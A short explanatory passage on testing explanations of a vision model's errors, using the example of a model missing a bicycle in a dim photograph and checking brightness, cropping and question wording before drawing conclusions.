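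An analogy is most useful when it leads to a test that it could fail. Suppose a model misses a bicycle in a dim photograph and someone suggests that it was too dark to see. They can brighten the photograph and ask again. If the model still misses the bicycle, they might try a change that would make no difference to a person, such as cropping the picture so that the bicycle takes up more of the square that the encoder receives. They should also check whether the wording of the question caused the mistake before concluding that the model can't recognise bicycles in the dark.
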